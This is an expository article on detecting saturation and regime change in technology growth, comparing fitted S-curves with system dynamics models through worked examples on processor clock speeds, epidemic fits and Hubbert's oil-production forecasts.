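# Detecting saturation and regime change in technology growth: curve fitting and structural models compared

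## Two ways to forecast growth, and what can end it

Technology forecasting means estimating how much of a technology there will be, or how well it will perform, at a later date. Utilities do it before they build power stations, chipmakers before they build factories and AI companies before they order data centres, because these investments take years to complete. Forecasters have two broad ways to predict a technology's growth. In curve fitting, they choose a mathematical curve that matches the past values of a quantity and extend it forward. In a structural model, they compute growth from its causes and limits, such as investment, supply, demand and resources.

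While growth continues at its old pace, curve fitting and structural models often give similar forecasts. They differ when the process behind the trend changes permanently and the old growth rate no longer applies. Such a regime change can be a slowdown, a stop or an acceleration. The main test of a forecasting method is whether it can detect a regime change, and how early.

### Exponential and S-shaped curves

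A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size. With N for the quantity, t for time and r for the growth rate:

dN/dt = rN

The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. The quantity doubles in a fixed time, ln 2 divided by r, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Road Maps Glossary* approximates as 0.7 divided by the growth rate. By that rule, the doubling time is seven years at 10% annual growth and two years at 35%. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. The simplest curve-fitting forecast extends that line.

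Nothing physical doubles for ever. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published an equation for populations that run out of room, the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of K still left to grow into. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The solution, N(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), is a symmetrical S. The curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down at its inflection point, t₀, when N is half of K. Percentage growth declines from the start, but so slowly at first that the decline is easy to overlook. When N is a tenth of K, percentage growth is still 90% of r.

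The London actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced the Gompertz curve in 1825 to describe human mortality. It is also S-shaped, and its equation is dN/dt = rN ln(K/N). Its inflection point comes earlier than the logistic curve's, at about 37% of the ceiling, and it then approaches the ceiling slowly. If yearly additions peak when a quantity stands at 100, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 200 and a Gompertz curve at about 270. Before the peak, the ceiling is even harder to estimate because early data barely constrain it.

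### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics is a kind of structural modelling that Jay Forrester began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956. It builds a simulation from a few standard parts. A stock is an accumulated amount, like the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. A reinforcing loop turns growth into more growth. A balancing loop pushes a stock towards a limit or a goal. There may also be a delay between a cause and its effect.

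Take an invented town with 100 charging stations for electric cars and enough traffic to keep 1,000 in business. The stock is the installed base of stations and the flow is the number that builders add each year. More stations make electric cars more practical, more cars attract more builders, and so additions rise with the installed base. That is the reinforcing loop. The balancing loop runs through profit: as stations use up the available traffic, each one earns less and builders lose interest. In numbers,

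additions per year = 0.5 × stations × (1 − stations/1,000)

In year 0 the flow is 0.5 × 100 × 0.9 = 45, so the town has 145 stations in year 1. The next flow is 0.5 × 145 × 0.855 = 62, which makes 207 in year 2.

Now suppose that builders rely on market figures that are two years old. The bracket becomes 1 − (stations two years ago)/1,000. If the town also had 100 stations in the two years before the run begins, the flow in year 1 is 0.5 × 145 × 0.9 = 65 instead of 62, a small difference that compounds over time.

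| Year | Stations, current figures | Stations, figures two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 145 | 145 |
| 2 | 207 | 210 |
| 3 | 289 | 305 |
| 5 | 511 | 607 |
| 7 | 752 | 1,049 |
| 9 | 910 | 1,369 |
| 10 | 951 | 1,336 |
| 12 | 987 | 950 |

With current figures the town follows an S-curve and settles at 1,000. With old figures it overshoots, peaks at 1,369 in year 9, falls back below the limit by year 12 as stations close, and then swings around 1,000 by smaller and smaller amounts. The outcome can be worse if the overshoot damages the limit itself, as overfishing does to a fishery. i2Insights' *Four core concepts for expanding a systems view to system dynamics* attributes overshoot and collapse to that structure, a delayed balancing loop that erodes the carrying capacity.

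The delay also hides early signs of a limit. With current figures, yearly growth falls from 45% to 43% and then 40% over the first three years, a slight slowdown that a careful analyst might notice. With old figures, growth is exactly 45% in all three years, so an analyst fitting curves in year 3 would see a perfect exponential. An analyst using the structural model could have computed the overshoot in year 0, given the right values for the traffic, the delay and the growth rate. Those values have to come from outside the series, such as from traffic counts or interviews with builders, and an error in any of them would affect the forecast directly.

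The logistic equation can serve either approach. NetLogo (2005), a programming environment for simulations, has a teaching model that produces the logistic curve from a single stock, n, by adding n(1 − n) at each step. The equation is a fitted curve if a forecaster estimates its ceiling, K, from past values of the series, and a small structural model if K comes from a count of the available traffic.

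### Events that look alike on a chart

A growth curve that bends downwards may be approaching a ceiling. The logistic and Gompertz equations both describe such a curve, with yearly additions that rise, peak and then shrink towards zero.

A rate limit produces a similar bend by other means. It caps the flow and leaves the stock free to grow:

dN/dt = the smaller of rN and c

Here c is the most that anyone can add in a year. Growth is exponential until rN reaches c and linear after that, and N has no upper limit. *Limits to Growth*, an article from the modelling software maker isee systems, also distinguishes a limit on a quantity's level from a limit on its rate of growth.

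The charging stations show how hard it is to tell a ceiling from a rate limit early on. If the town has unlimited traffic and 45% growth, but only enough electricians to install 100 stations a year, it has 505 stations in year 5 and 805 in year 8. The town nearing its ceiling has 511 and 845. The two totals stay within 7% of each other for ten years. By year 12 they are 1,205 and 987, and by year 20 the rate-limited town has about 2,005 stations while the other has stopped at 1,000. Annual additions show the difference sooner than totals do. From year 5 they are 125, 116, 93 and 65 under the ceiling, and a steady 100 under the rate limit.

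Growth can also continue exponentially at a lower rate, though whether energy sources follow this pattern is disputed. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, of the oil company Shell's scenario team, argued in *Nature* in 2009 that a new energy source grows exponentially until it supplies a material share of the world's energy, and linearly afterwards. The climate researcher Glen Peters disagreed, in comments that appear in Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020). He reads the historical record as showing that older sources other than nuclear power were still growing exponentially, but more slowly because energy sources crowd one another out. For the later phase, Peters's model is dN/dt = r₂N, with r₂ lower than the initial growth rate, and Kramer and Haigh's is dN/dt = c, with c constant. On a logarithmic chart, Peters's later phase is a straight line with a gentler slope, while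 Kramer and Haigh's is a curve that keeps flattening, and it takes a long run of data to tell them apart.

Replacement of one technology by another gives a bend that later reverses. Each technology has its own ceiling, and the total is a sum of logistic curves:

N(t) = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂))) + …

The total flattens as the old technology matures and climbs again when its successor takes off, forming a stack of S-curves. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying Capacity*, got a similar shape by letting the ceiling K rise along a logistic curve, and fitted this model to the populations of several countries. A flat stretch may therefore be a pause between two technologies, and a curve fitted only to the older one contains no information about the newer one.

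Measurement saturation happens when a measure nears its upper limit, so it can flatten a growth curve without any change in the growth equation. A bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kilograms gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that. Similarly, scores on a test with a fixed set of questions flatten once the best candidates answer nearly all of them correctly, whether or not ability is still growing. Only a harder test can show whether growth has slowed.

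### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps its circuits take each second; one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Clock speeds rose for decades and then reached a limit that engineers had already calculated.

*Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), a conference paper by an Intel executive, reports that the clock speed of Intel's leading processors climbed fast at first and flattened in the mid-1980s. It picked up again when manufacturers moved from nMOS transistor circuits to CMOS, and then almost doubled every two years. An S-curve fitted during the pause would have wrongly indicated saturation. Simple extrapolation also underestimated growth. In 1989 Intel extended 20 years of data and forecast a processor of over 0.25 GHz for 2000. Clock speeds rose 50-fold in the following decade, and by the end of 2000 Intel was selling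 a 1.5 GHz chip.

Much of this growth rested on Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (kappa) and reduce the supply voltage by the same factor, the smaller transistor switches κ times faster. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, derive what happens to the heat:

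power density = gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

= κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Each generation could hold more transistors and run them faster, at the same heat per square millimetre.

The result depends on the voltage coming down in step. By about 2000 it no longer did, because transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design group of the industry's joint technology roadmap, said in his lecture *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) that voltage was falling to 0.85 of its old value per generation, where the ideal was 0.7. In the equation, that makes power density grow by almost half with every generation. Shekhar Borkar of Intel also found in 1999 that clock frequency had doubled each generation, instead of rising by the 43% that scaling predicts, partly because designers were fitting fewer logic steps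 into each clock cycle. With both effects included, power density roughly doubles per generation. After three generations it has risen about eightfold, and cooling cannot keep up at a price that buyers of desktop computers will pay.

Gelsinger had done a version of this calculation. He extended the trends in transistor count, chip size, voltage and frequency to 2008, found the resulting power "prohibitively large for any practical application", and suggested putting several processors on one chip. Yet he ended the same paper by forecasting that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reports that he repeated the 30 GHz figure, for a typical desktop computer, in a March 2002 speech. According to IT World Canada, he forecast 15 GHz for 2010 when he spoke in Tokyo shortly before Intel launched a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

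The Pentium 4 peaked at 3.8 GHz in late 2004. In September of that year Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, told developers that the industry faced an "inflection point" in the move to chips with two or more processor cores, as Intel's *Keynote Transcript* records. Desktop processors in 2010 ran at between 3 and 4 GHz, about a fifth of the low end of Gelsinger's range. He had extrapolated transistor counts in the same sentence, and that forecast came true. Intel's six-core desktop chip of 2010 had about 1.2 billion transistors.

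The industry's roadmap did little better, despite its engineering detail and more than 800 contributors. Its 1999 edition put clock speeds at 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005, as Design & Reuse (2001) reported while the next edition was in draft. The 2001 edition raised those figures to 4.0 and 5.2 GHz and continued to 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The roadmap therefore moved in the wrong direction about three years before growth stopped. Its contributors had seen that frequency could not keep doubling every generation, because half of the past gains came from cutting the logic steps per tick, and that number was close to its practical minimum. Kahng also noted that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016, and the clock figures made sense only if it did. The figures were partly targets for suppliers rather than pure forecasts, and Kahng listed "requirement" against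 "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. Still, the roadmap didn't include a power limit in its clock-speed model until the 2007 edition, some three years after clock speeds had stalled. That edition cut long-run growth from 17% to about 8% a year.

Clock speed is a rate, and the heat limit acts on it as c does in the rate-limit equation, so the total number of steps a processor has completed keeps rising by a fixed amount each second. A chart of clock speed alone looks more like a quantity at its ceiling, though a soft one, since Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. The kind of slowdown a forecaster finds can therefore depend on which quantity they plot.

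### How to judge a forecast

A fair comparison of curve fitting and structural models starts with forecasts recorded in dated documents, so that hindsight cannot improve them. Those forecasts then need an out-of-sample test, which checks them against data not used to make them.

A correct value at one date is weak evidence that a forecast is sound. Kahng's lecture included an older roadmap scenario in which innovation dries up and clock speed doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. It gives 3.4 GHz for 2011, very close to the actual speed, but 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the speed of chips already on sale. The scenario did not include a plateau, and its slowly rising curve happened to cross the real one around 2011.

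The date of the signal therefore matters as well as the number. Lead time is the interval between the date a method first signals a regime change and the date the change takes hold. When the signal comes from the data, a statistical fit can place the change at a date, called the breakpoint, well before anyone could have detected it, so only the detection date is useful to a forecaster.

A miss is a regime change that the method did not signal, and a false alarm is a signalled change that did not occur. Forecasters can avoid every false alarm by always extending the exponential, but they will then miss every turn. If they instead announce saturation every year, they will catch every slowdown but be wrong most of the time. Extrapolation and the roadmap both missed the mid-2000s halt in clock speed growth. Gelsinger's power calculation signalled trouble more than three years ahead, which is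 a good lead time, but it did not give a date or speed at which growth would end, and he did not account for it in his own headline figure.

Some forecasts are hard to score. A warning that growth must slow "eventually" cannot be proven wrong, so it gets no credit when growth does slow. Structural forecasts often depend on a condition, such as investment continuing at its present level, and if that condition does not hold, the outcome provides little evidence about the model. Forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed cannot be scored yet.

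## Why early data do not show where growth will stop

Forecasters fit an S-curve to a growing technology to estimate its ceiling before growth reaches it. This works only if the ceiling is identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it to a useful range. Early data almost never do, and the logistic equation shows why.

### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

Write x for e^(r(t − t₀)). The logistic solution is then N = Kx/(1 + x). When x is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the curve nearly coincides with the exponential E = Kx. Its shortfall, as a fraction of that exponential, is

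(E − N)/E = 1 − 1/(1 + x) = x/(1 + x) = N/K

The gap therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached. The logistic curve lies 1% below its early exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point.

Errors of a few per cent are ordinary in technology data, and some are far larger. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of his old figures had since changed by up to 80% (*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, 2007).

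Forecasters also have to estimate the early exponential from the same readings they use to look for a slowdown, and fitting it to those readings removes most of the gap between the exponential and the true curve. A quantity that initially doubles every seven months (r = (ln 2)/7, or 0.099 per month) climbs from 1% to 10% of its ceiling in about 24 months and ends that period 10% below its original exponential. But an exponential refitted to those 24 months has a doubling time of 7.3 months and misses the true curve by about 2% at most. If each monthly reading has an independent error of 5%, the remaining bend is smaller than its statistical uncertainty.

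The logistic equation also gives the time left. Solving it for t shows that r(t − t₀) = ln(N/(K − N)), which is −ln 9 at 10% of the ceiling and zero at 50%. The passage from 10% to the inflection point therefore takes

ln 9 / r = 2.197/0.099 ≈ 22 months

The whole warning period lasts 3.2 doubling times whatever the ceiling is, or a little over six years for a technology that doubles every two years.

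### Three futures from the same readings

The first column of figures below shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and an initial doubling time of seven months. The second shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and the third shows an exponential, which has no ceiling. Both were fitted to the first curve's values for months 0 to 24.

| Month | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
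|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 12 | 3.21 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 18 | 5.66 | 5.62 | 5.61 |
| 24 | 9.81 | 9.93 | 9.94 |
| 36 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| 48 | 54 | 90 | 98 |
| 60 | 79 | 239 | 307 |
| 72 | 93 | 497 | 962 |

For two years the fitted curves stay within 1.4% of the first curve. Four years later the highest curve is ten times the lowest. The first curve is about 7% below the extended exponential in month 30 and 16% below it in month 36, and it passes its inflection point in month 46. A forecaster whose measurements are accurate to within 10% might therefore suspect a slowdown about a year before the inflection point, but would still not know whether the slowdown came from a ceiling, a rate limit or a slower exponential.

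### Where fitted curves put the turning point

Many forecasters have fitted S-curves to early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) collects examples, including decades of premature forecasts that oil production was about to peak. In July 2020, one research group predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and reach 14.12 million worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

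New waves of infection, which no curve fitted to the first wave could have predicted, caused part of that error. In a cleaner test, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and refitted a logistic curve as each new data point arrived. Until the contagion reached its true inflection point, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, and the estimated final number of cases was unstable. Across their examples, fits tended to place the inflection point close to the present and left the ceiling highly uncertain. These faults are linked, because a logistic curve with its inflection point today has a ceiling at twice today's level.

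A single bad reading can produce either fault. Suppose the month-24 figure in the table is 10% too low, at 8.8, and the other four are exact. The best-fitting logistic curve, with errors measured in percentage terms, then has a ceiling of about 28 instead of 100. If the reading is 10% too high, growth seems to be speeding up and the fitted curve has no ceiling, so there is no S-curve to publish.

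Practitioners know about this bias. Modis writes that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. He tried to correct for it, but ten years later his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates still turned out to be 18% too low.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured the effect in marketing. They studied the Bass model, an S-curve for the spread of new products in which some people buy independently and others imitate earlier buyers. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters was associated with a rise of about 5% in the estimated market size, which is the curve's ceiling. In simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the estimated ceiling could still be 20% too low, so a wrong choice of curve cannot be the only cause.

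### Limits that leave no trace in early data

With perfect readings the logistic ceiling would be easy to find. The curve has three parameters, and three exact points determine them. But growth need not be logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from this. They write a general S-curve as

dN/dt = rN × H(N)

where H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as N rises from zero to the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H = 1 − N/K, which begins to fall immediately. Their counterexample is

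H(N) = the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2N/K

In this model, the term that slows growth stays at exactly 1 until N reaches K/2, half the ceiling. Growth is exponential up to that point, which is also the inflection point, and slows from then on. Two such curves with the same starting value and initial growth rate but ceilings of 1,000 and 5,000 are identical until N reaches 500, so even infinitely many perfect readings below 500 could not show which curve they came from.

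Real limits on growth can be invisible in early data. Early adopters of a technology may behave differently from later buyers, in which case their purchases contain no information about the later market. Similarly, the heat limit on processors had little effect on clock speed growth while Dennard scaling held.

Acceleration is also hard to detect early. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled improvements to a technology that arrive at random, each multiplying its capability. A constant arrival rate gives steady exponential growth, and a rising one gives acceleration. To distinguish them, an observer needs about

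n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises the rate by 1%, n is about 69, and by then the rate has already doubled. This is a best case, because the observer in the model knows the starting rate and the size of the possible increase and sees every improvement.

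### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, estimated how uncertain such fits are by making some 35,000 of them, under varied conditions, to artificial logistic data with random errors added. Their rule of thumb is that if at least half of the S-curve has been observed and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence.

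Half of the curve means data up to the inflection point. In the seven-month example, that is month 46, just after the warning period ends. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic, since every simulated series was logistic.

When measurement errors are larger, even the first half of the curve is not enough to estimate the ceiling. *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, describes a simulation with 16 readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The random errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the curve's earliest values. With data only up to the inflection point, the fitting software failed to find an answer. With data up to 88% of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with data up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. One reader repeated the exercise with 10,000 readings from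 the early part of the curve and could estimate the growth rate well, but not the ceiling.

Any rule of this type is also circular, because a forecaster needs the ceiling to know what fraction of the curve they have seen. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, refitted completed outbreaks day by day and treated a forecast as unreliable while its predicted final total was more than three times the current one. Sandberg and colleagues object that the predicted total is itself in doubt. In the fit with one low reading, the predicted ceiling of 28 is 72% too low, but the forecast would almost pass the test because 28 is just over three times the last reading.

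### Good fits and bad forecasts

A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast, because curves that fit the data equally well can give very different forecasts. Li and colleagues cite a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population data. The curve predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which is impossible.

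Forecasters often choose a curve by how well it fits the existing data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, for example, preferred an S-curve for the length of tasks AI can complete because it had the lowest squared error on the data used to fit it. To test how well such choices work, Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, grouped 29 growth models by when the inflection point occurs and applied them to simulated data. They found it easier to identify a group of plausible models than the best one.

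The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts from early data. A Gompertz curve fitted to the first five values in the table's ceiling-100 column matches all of them to within about 0.3%, but its ceiling is more than a trillion instead of 100, and its inflection point is over 75 years away instead of 22 months. The logistic equation makes percentage growth fall in proportion to N, whereas the Gompertz equation makes it fall in proportion to the logarithm of N. Percentage growth has dropped only slightly by month 24. A modest further rise in N would reduce it to zero under the logistic equation, but N would have to multiply many times over to do so under the Gompertz equation. The choice of curve also affects estimates from real data, though less severely. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection* reports that Gompertz, logistic and Richards curves fitted to the same coral reef data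 gave growth timescales of 712, 400 and 259 days.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the loss function, the measure of error that the fit minimises. Squared errors in N give most weight to the largest readings. In the table, a 10% error in month 24 counts 96 times as much as a 10% error in month 0. Squared errors in the logarithm of N weight equal percentage errors equally. If the month-24 reading is 10% too low, the logarithmic fit gives the ceiling of 28 mentioned above, while the raw fit gives about 22 because it follows the faulty reading more closely. An error in the first reading would count for more in the logarithmic fit than in the raw fit. Logarithms suit data whose errors are a steady percentage of the total, and raw values suit data whose errors have a steady absolute size, but a short series may not be enough to tell which kind of error it has.

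Forecasters must also decide whether to fit the amount added in each period or the cumulative total. Modis fitted both Microsoft's quarterly revenue and its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. Fitting quarterly revenue assumes that the company is a lasting institution whose revenue levels off, while fitting cumulative revenue assumes that it is a passing product whose revenue eventually falls to zero. The revenue data alone were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

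### Bringing in information from outside

The early readings contain so little information about the ceiling that a better forecast needs information from elsewhere. Forecasters can add it through a prior, a probability distribution over possible values that they set before fitting. Sandberg and colleagues tested this on five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They assumed that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These averages were close to the true ceiling partly because it was the midpoint of the prior, and individual estimates were much less certain than the averages.

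A prior can also come from other instances of growth, if they are similar enough. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, fitted curves to many countries jointly so that data from one could inform the estimates for another. Their central forecast for the United States was a final total of 1.76 million cases, but the country had about 20 million by the end of 2020.

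Forecasters can publish a range for the ceiling instead of a single value. *Weather-inspired ensemble-based probabilistic prediction of COVID-19* (2020) uses a technique from meteorology to do this, running many randomly altered logistic curves and reporting their spread. It recommends not estimating a ceiling until the data clearly depart from an exponential. A spread of logistic curves still leaves out the possibility that growth is not logistic, which is why Meade and Islam combined forecasts from several models. A range based on the first 24 months of the table should have no upper limit.

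When a single number is unavoidable, Modis fits the data several times with different weights and, within reason, keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the damping starts early and then weakens.

Independent knowledge of the limit helps most. If a forecaster knows K from a count of potential customers, the latest reading immediately gives N/K, and with the growth rate it gives a date for the inflection point. In a simple epidemic model the ceiling follows from the population P and the number of people each patient infects, R₀:

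K = P(1 − 1/R₀)

Infections pass their peak once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is a third when R₀ = 1.5 and two thirds when R₀ = 3. Calculating the ceiling from the process that causes it is the first step towards a structural model. The ceiling remains uncertain, however, because R₀ is hard to measure early in an outbreak.

### The same problem in structural models

Structural models have more parameters than fitted curves, and the data may not determine those either. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the noisy data at hand do. A model can be structurally identifiable without being practically identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that a generalised Richards curve, an S-curve with extra shape parameters,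 is structurally identifiable. Yet in *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014), a similar generalised logistic curve produced almost identical growth from different parameter values. Van den Bulte and Lilien likewise found that extra free parameters made their estimates drift more.

Adding one realistic cause can make even perfect data insufficient. Suppose that a fraction d of the charging stations in the earlier example closes each year:

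dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − dN = (r − d)N − (r/K)N²

The growth curve depends only on r − d and r/K, so fitting it cannot determine r, d and K separately. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) shows this for a logistic model with an explicit death term. One town might have r = 0.5, d = 0.1 and K = 1,000, and another r = 0.8, d = 0.4 and K = 1,600. If they start with the same number of stations, both follow the same curve and level off at 800. If the closure rate d then halves, the first town levels off at 900 and the second at 1,200. A forecaster could not predict the new level even from a perfect fit to the earlier data.

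Sandberg and colleagues built a similar pair of epidemic models, each with the population split into a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one model, 80% of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but the infection took ten days to incubate there instead of one. The two models' case numbers were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged sharply.

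A blood test for immunity would have distinguished the two epidemics on the first day, and a count of closures would distinguish the two towns. Arthur notes in *Comparing parameter estimation methods for service-based diffusion models* that system dynamics modellers prefer to measure parameters directly in this way, but that this is impractical for models of a whole market because parameters such as the strength of imitation are averages over many buyers and cannot be observed directly.

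## Oil production: a fitted curve tested on a simulated industry

A country has a finite amount of oil, so there is a limit to the total its wells will ever produce, which oil forecasters call the ultimately recoverable resource. Cumulative production approaches this limit along some kind of S-curve, while annual production rises, peaks and falls towards zero. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used this relationship to forecast when American oil production would peak. In the 1980s system dynamics modellers tested the curve-fitting method he later developed on a simulated oil industry whose limit they knew.

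### Hubbert's 1956 forecast

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) drew the curve of future production by hand, under two constraints. Production of a finite resource begins and ends at zero, and the area under the curve of annual production equals the total amount produced. A forecaster who knows that total and the production so far has little freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.

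Hubbert took his total from geologists' estimates, not from the curve. Lewis Weeks, of Standard Oil of New Jersey, had put the recoverable oil under American land at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. With a total of 150 billion, his curve peaked in 1965. He also drew a curve for 200 billion, which peaked in 1970, as Deming (2023) recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*.

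The logistic equation gives similar dates from the figures Hubbert had. By the end of 1955 the United States had produced about 53 billion barrels, 2.42 billion of them in that year. If the ceiling is 150 billion, then

r = (2.42/53)/(1 − 53/150) = 0.071 per year

years to the peak = ln((150 − 53)/53)/r = 8.6

Production then peaks in 1964 at rK/4, or about 2.6 billion barrels a year. With a ceiling of 200 billion barrels, the peak comes in 1972 at 3.1 billion barrels a year.

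Production peaked in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's higher curve predicted the right year but a peak of only 3 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. The US Geological Survey was much less accurate. In the early 1960s it estimated a total of 590 billion barrels and concluded that the size of the resource would not limit production capacity for at least 10 to 20 years.

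The date of a logistic peak is not very sensitive to the ceiling. In the same equations, raising the ceiling from 200 billion barrels to the Survey's 590 billion delays the peak by only 30 years, to 2002. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, calculated that each extra billion barrels in the world total would delay a logistic world peak by 4.7 days, or about 13 years per trillion barrels. A forecaster with only a rough estimate of the ceiling can therefore date the peak fairly well, as long as growth follows the curve.

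### Fitting the total

Hubbert's best-known success therefore relied on outside estimates of the ceiling. He first estimated it from the data in 1962, after the geologists' estimates had begun to diverge. He fitted logistic curves to cumulative production and to cumulative discoveries. Cumulative discoveries are production so far plus reserves, the oil that companies have found but not yet extracted. Companies must find oil before they can pump it, so the discovery curve bends first and gives an earlier warning.

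With Q for cumulative discoveries and Q∞ for the total, the logistic equation rearranges to

ln(Q∞/Q − 1) = c − rt

where c is a constant. The right-hand side is a straight line in time. The forecaster picks a trial value of Q∞, plots the left-hand side against time and checks how straight the line is, then repeats this with other values and keeps the straightest. The slope of that line gives r. Annual discoveries peak when Q reaches half of Q∞, and if production follows a logistic curve too, it peaks when cumulative production reaches the same level some years later.

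### A simulated world with a known amount of oil

Testing such an estimate on real oil takes decades, because nobody knows the true total until production has almost ended. Sterman and Richardson (1985), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Methods for Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, avoided the wait by simulating the world oil industry from 1900 to 2100 with a system dynamics model. They chose how much oil the model contained, then applied two estimation methods to the synthetic data it produced as if they were a historical record.

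Several feedback loops drive the model. A balancing loop represents depletion. Companies drill the most promising places first, so each discovery lowers the yield of the next well. In a reinforcing technology loop, the industry spends a fixed share of its revenue on research, which after an average of six years raises the fraction of oil that companies can find or extract. Costs and prices then fall, demand grows, and higher revenue pays for more research. The gains shrink as technology nears its limits.

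Price and demand form another balancing loop. When depletion raises costs, the price of oil rises and consumers gradually use less, with an average lag of 15 years. Synthetic fuels at $30 a barrel also take over part of the market, with an average lag of 10 years. Only the growth of the economy's capital stock is set outside the model.

In the simulation, improving technology at first outweighs depletion, and the yield from exploration rises from about 60 barrels per foot drilled in 1900 to nearly 200 in 1940. Depletion then lowers the yield. Production peaks shortly before 2020, at almost 40 billion barrels a year. The ground holds about 5,000 billion barrels, of which the best possible technology could recover 60%, or 3,000 billion. The industry extracts only about 2,700 billion, the total the two methods were meant to estimate, because synthetic fuels replace oil before technology reaches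 its limit.

For Hubbert's method, Sterman and Richardson replaced his judgement by eye with a regression. They ran it on cumulative discoveries from 1900 to 1970, then to 1980, and so on. The second method was geologic analogy, which the US Geological Survey used. It estimates the oil in unexplored rock from the yields of similar rock that companies have already drilled. Sterman and Richardson expressed it as a sum:

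total = production so far + reserves + extra oil from known fields as technology improves + oil expected in unexplored rock

They supplied exact figures for production, reserves and everything else already discovered. The method had to forecast only the future recovery rate, which it extrapolated from the recent trend, and the yield of unexplored areas, which it estimated from information that was on average ten years old. The estimates, in billions of barrels, were as follows.

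| Data up to | Hubbert's method | Geologic analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | infinite | 2,668 |
| 1980 | 5,500–6,500 | 3,280 |
| 1990 | 3,500–3,800 | 3,361 |
| 2000 | 3,000 | 3,521 |
| 2010 | 2,800 | 3,552 |
| 2020 | 2,750 | 3,545 |

In 1970, Hubbert's method estimated an infinite total, because economic growth, falling prices and better technology were making discoveries grow faster and faster, which hid the depletion already under way. In 1990 its estimate was still more than a third too high, but by 2000, some 18 years before the simulated peak, it was within 11% of the true total. From this, Sterman and Richardson conclude that the method can be accurate about twenty years ahead. The quality of the fit did not show which estimates were wrong. R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.99947 for the infinite total and 0.99925 for the nearly correct one in 2000.

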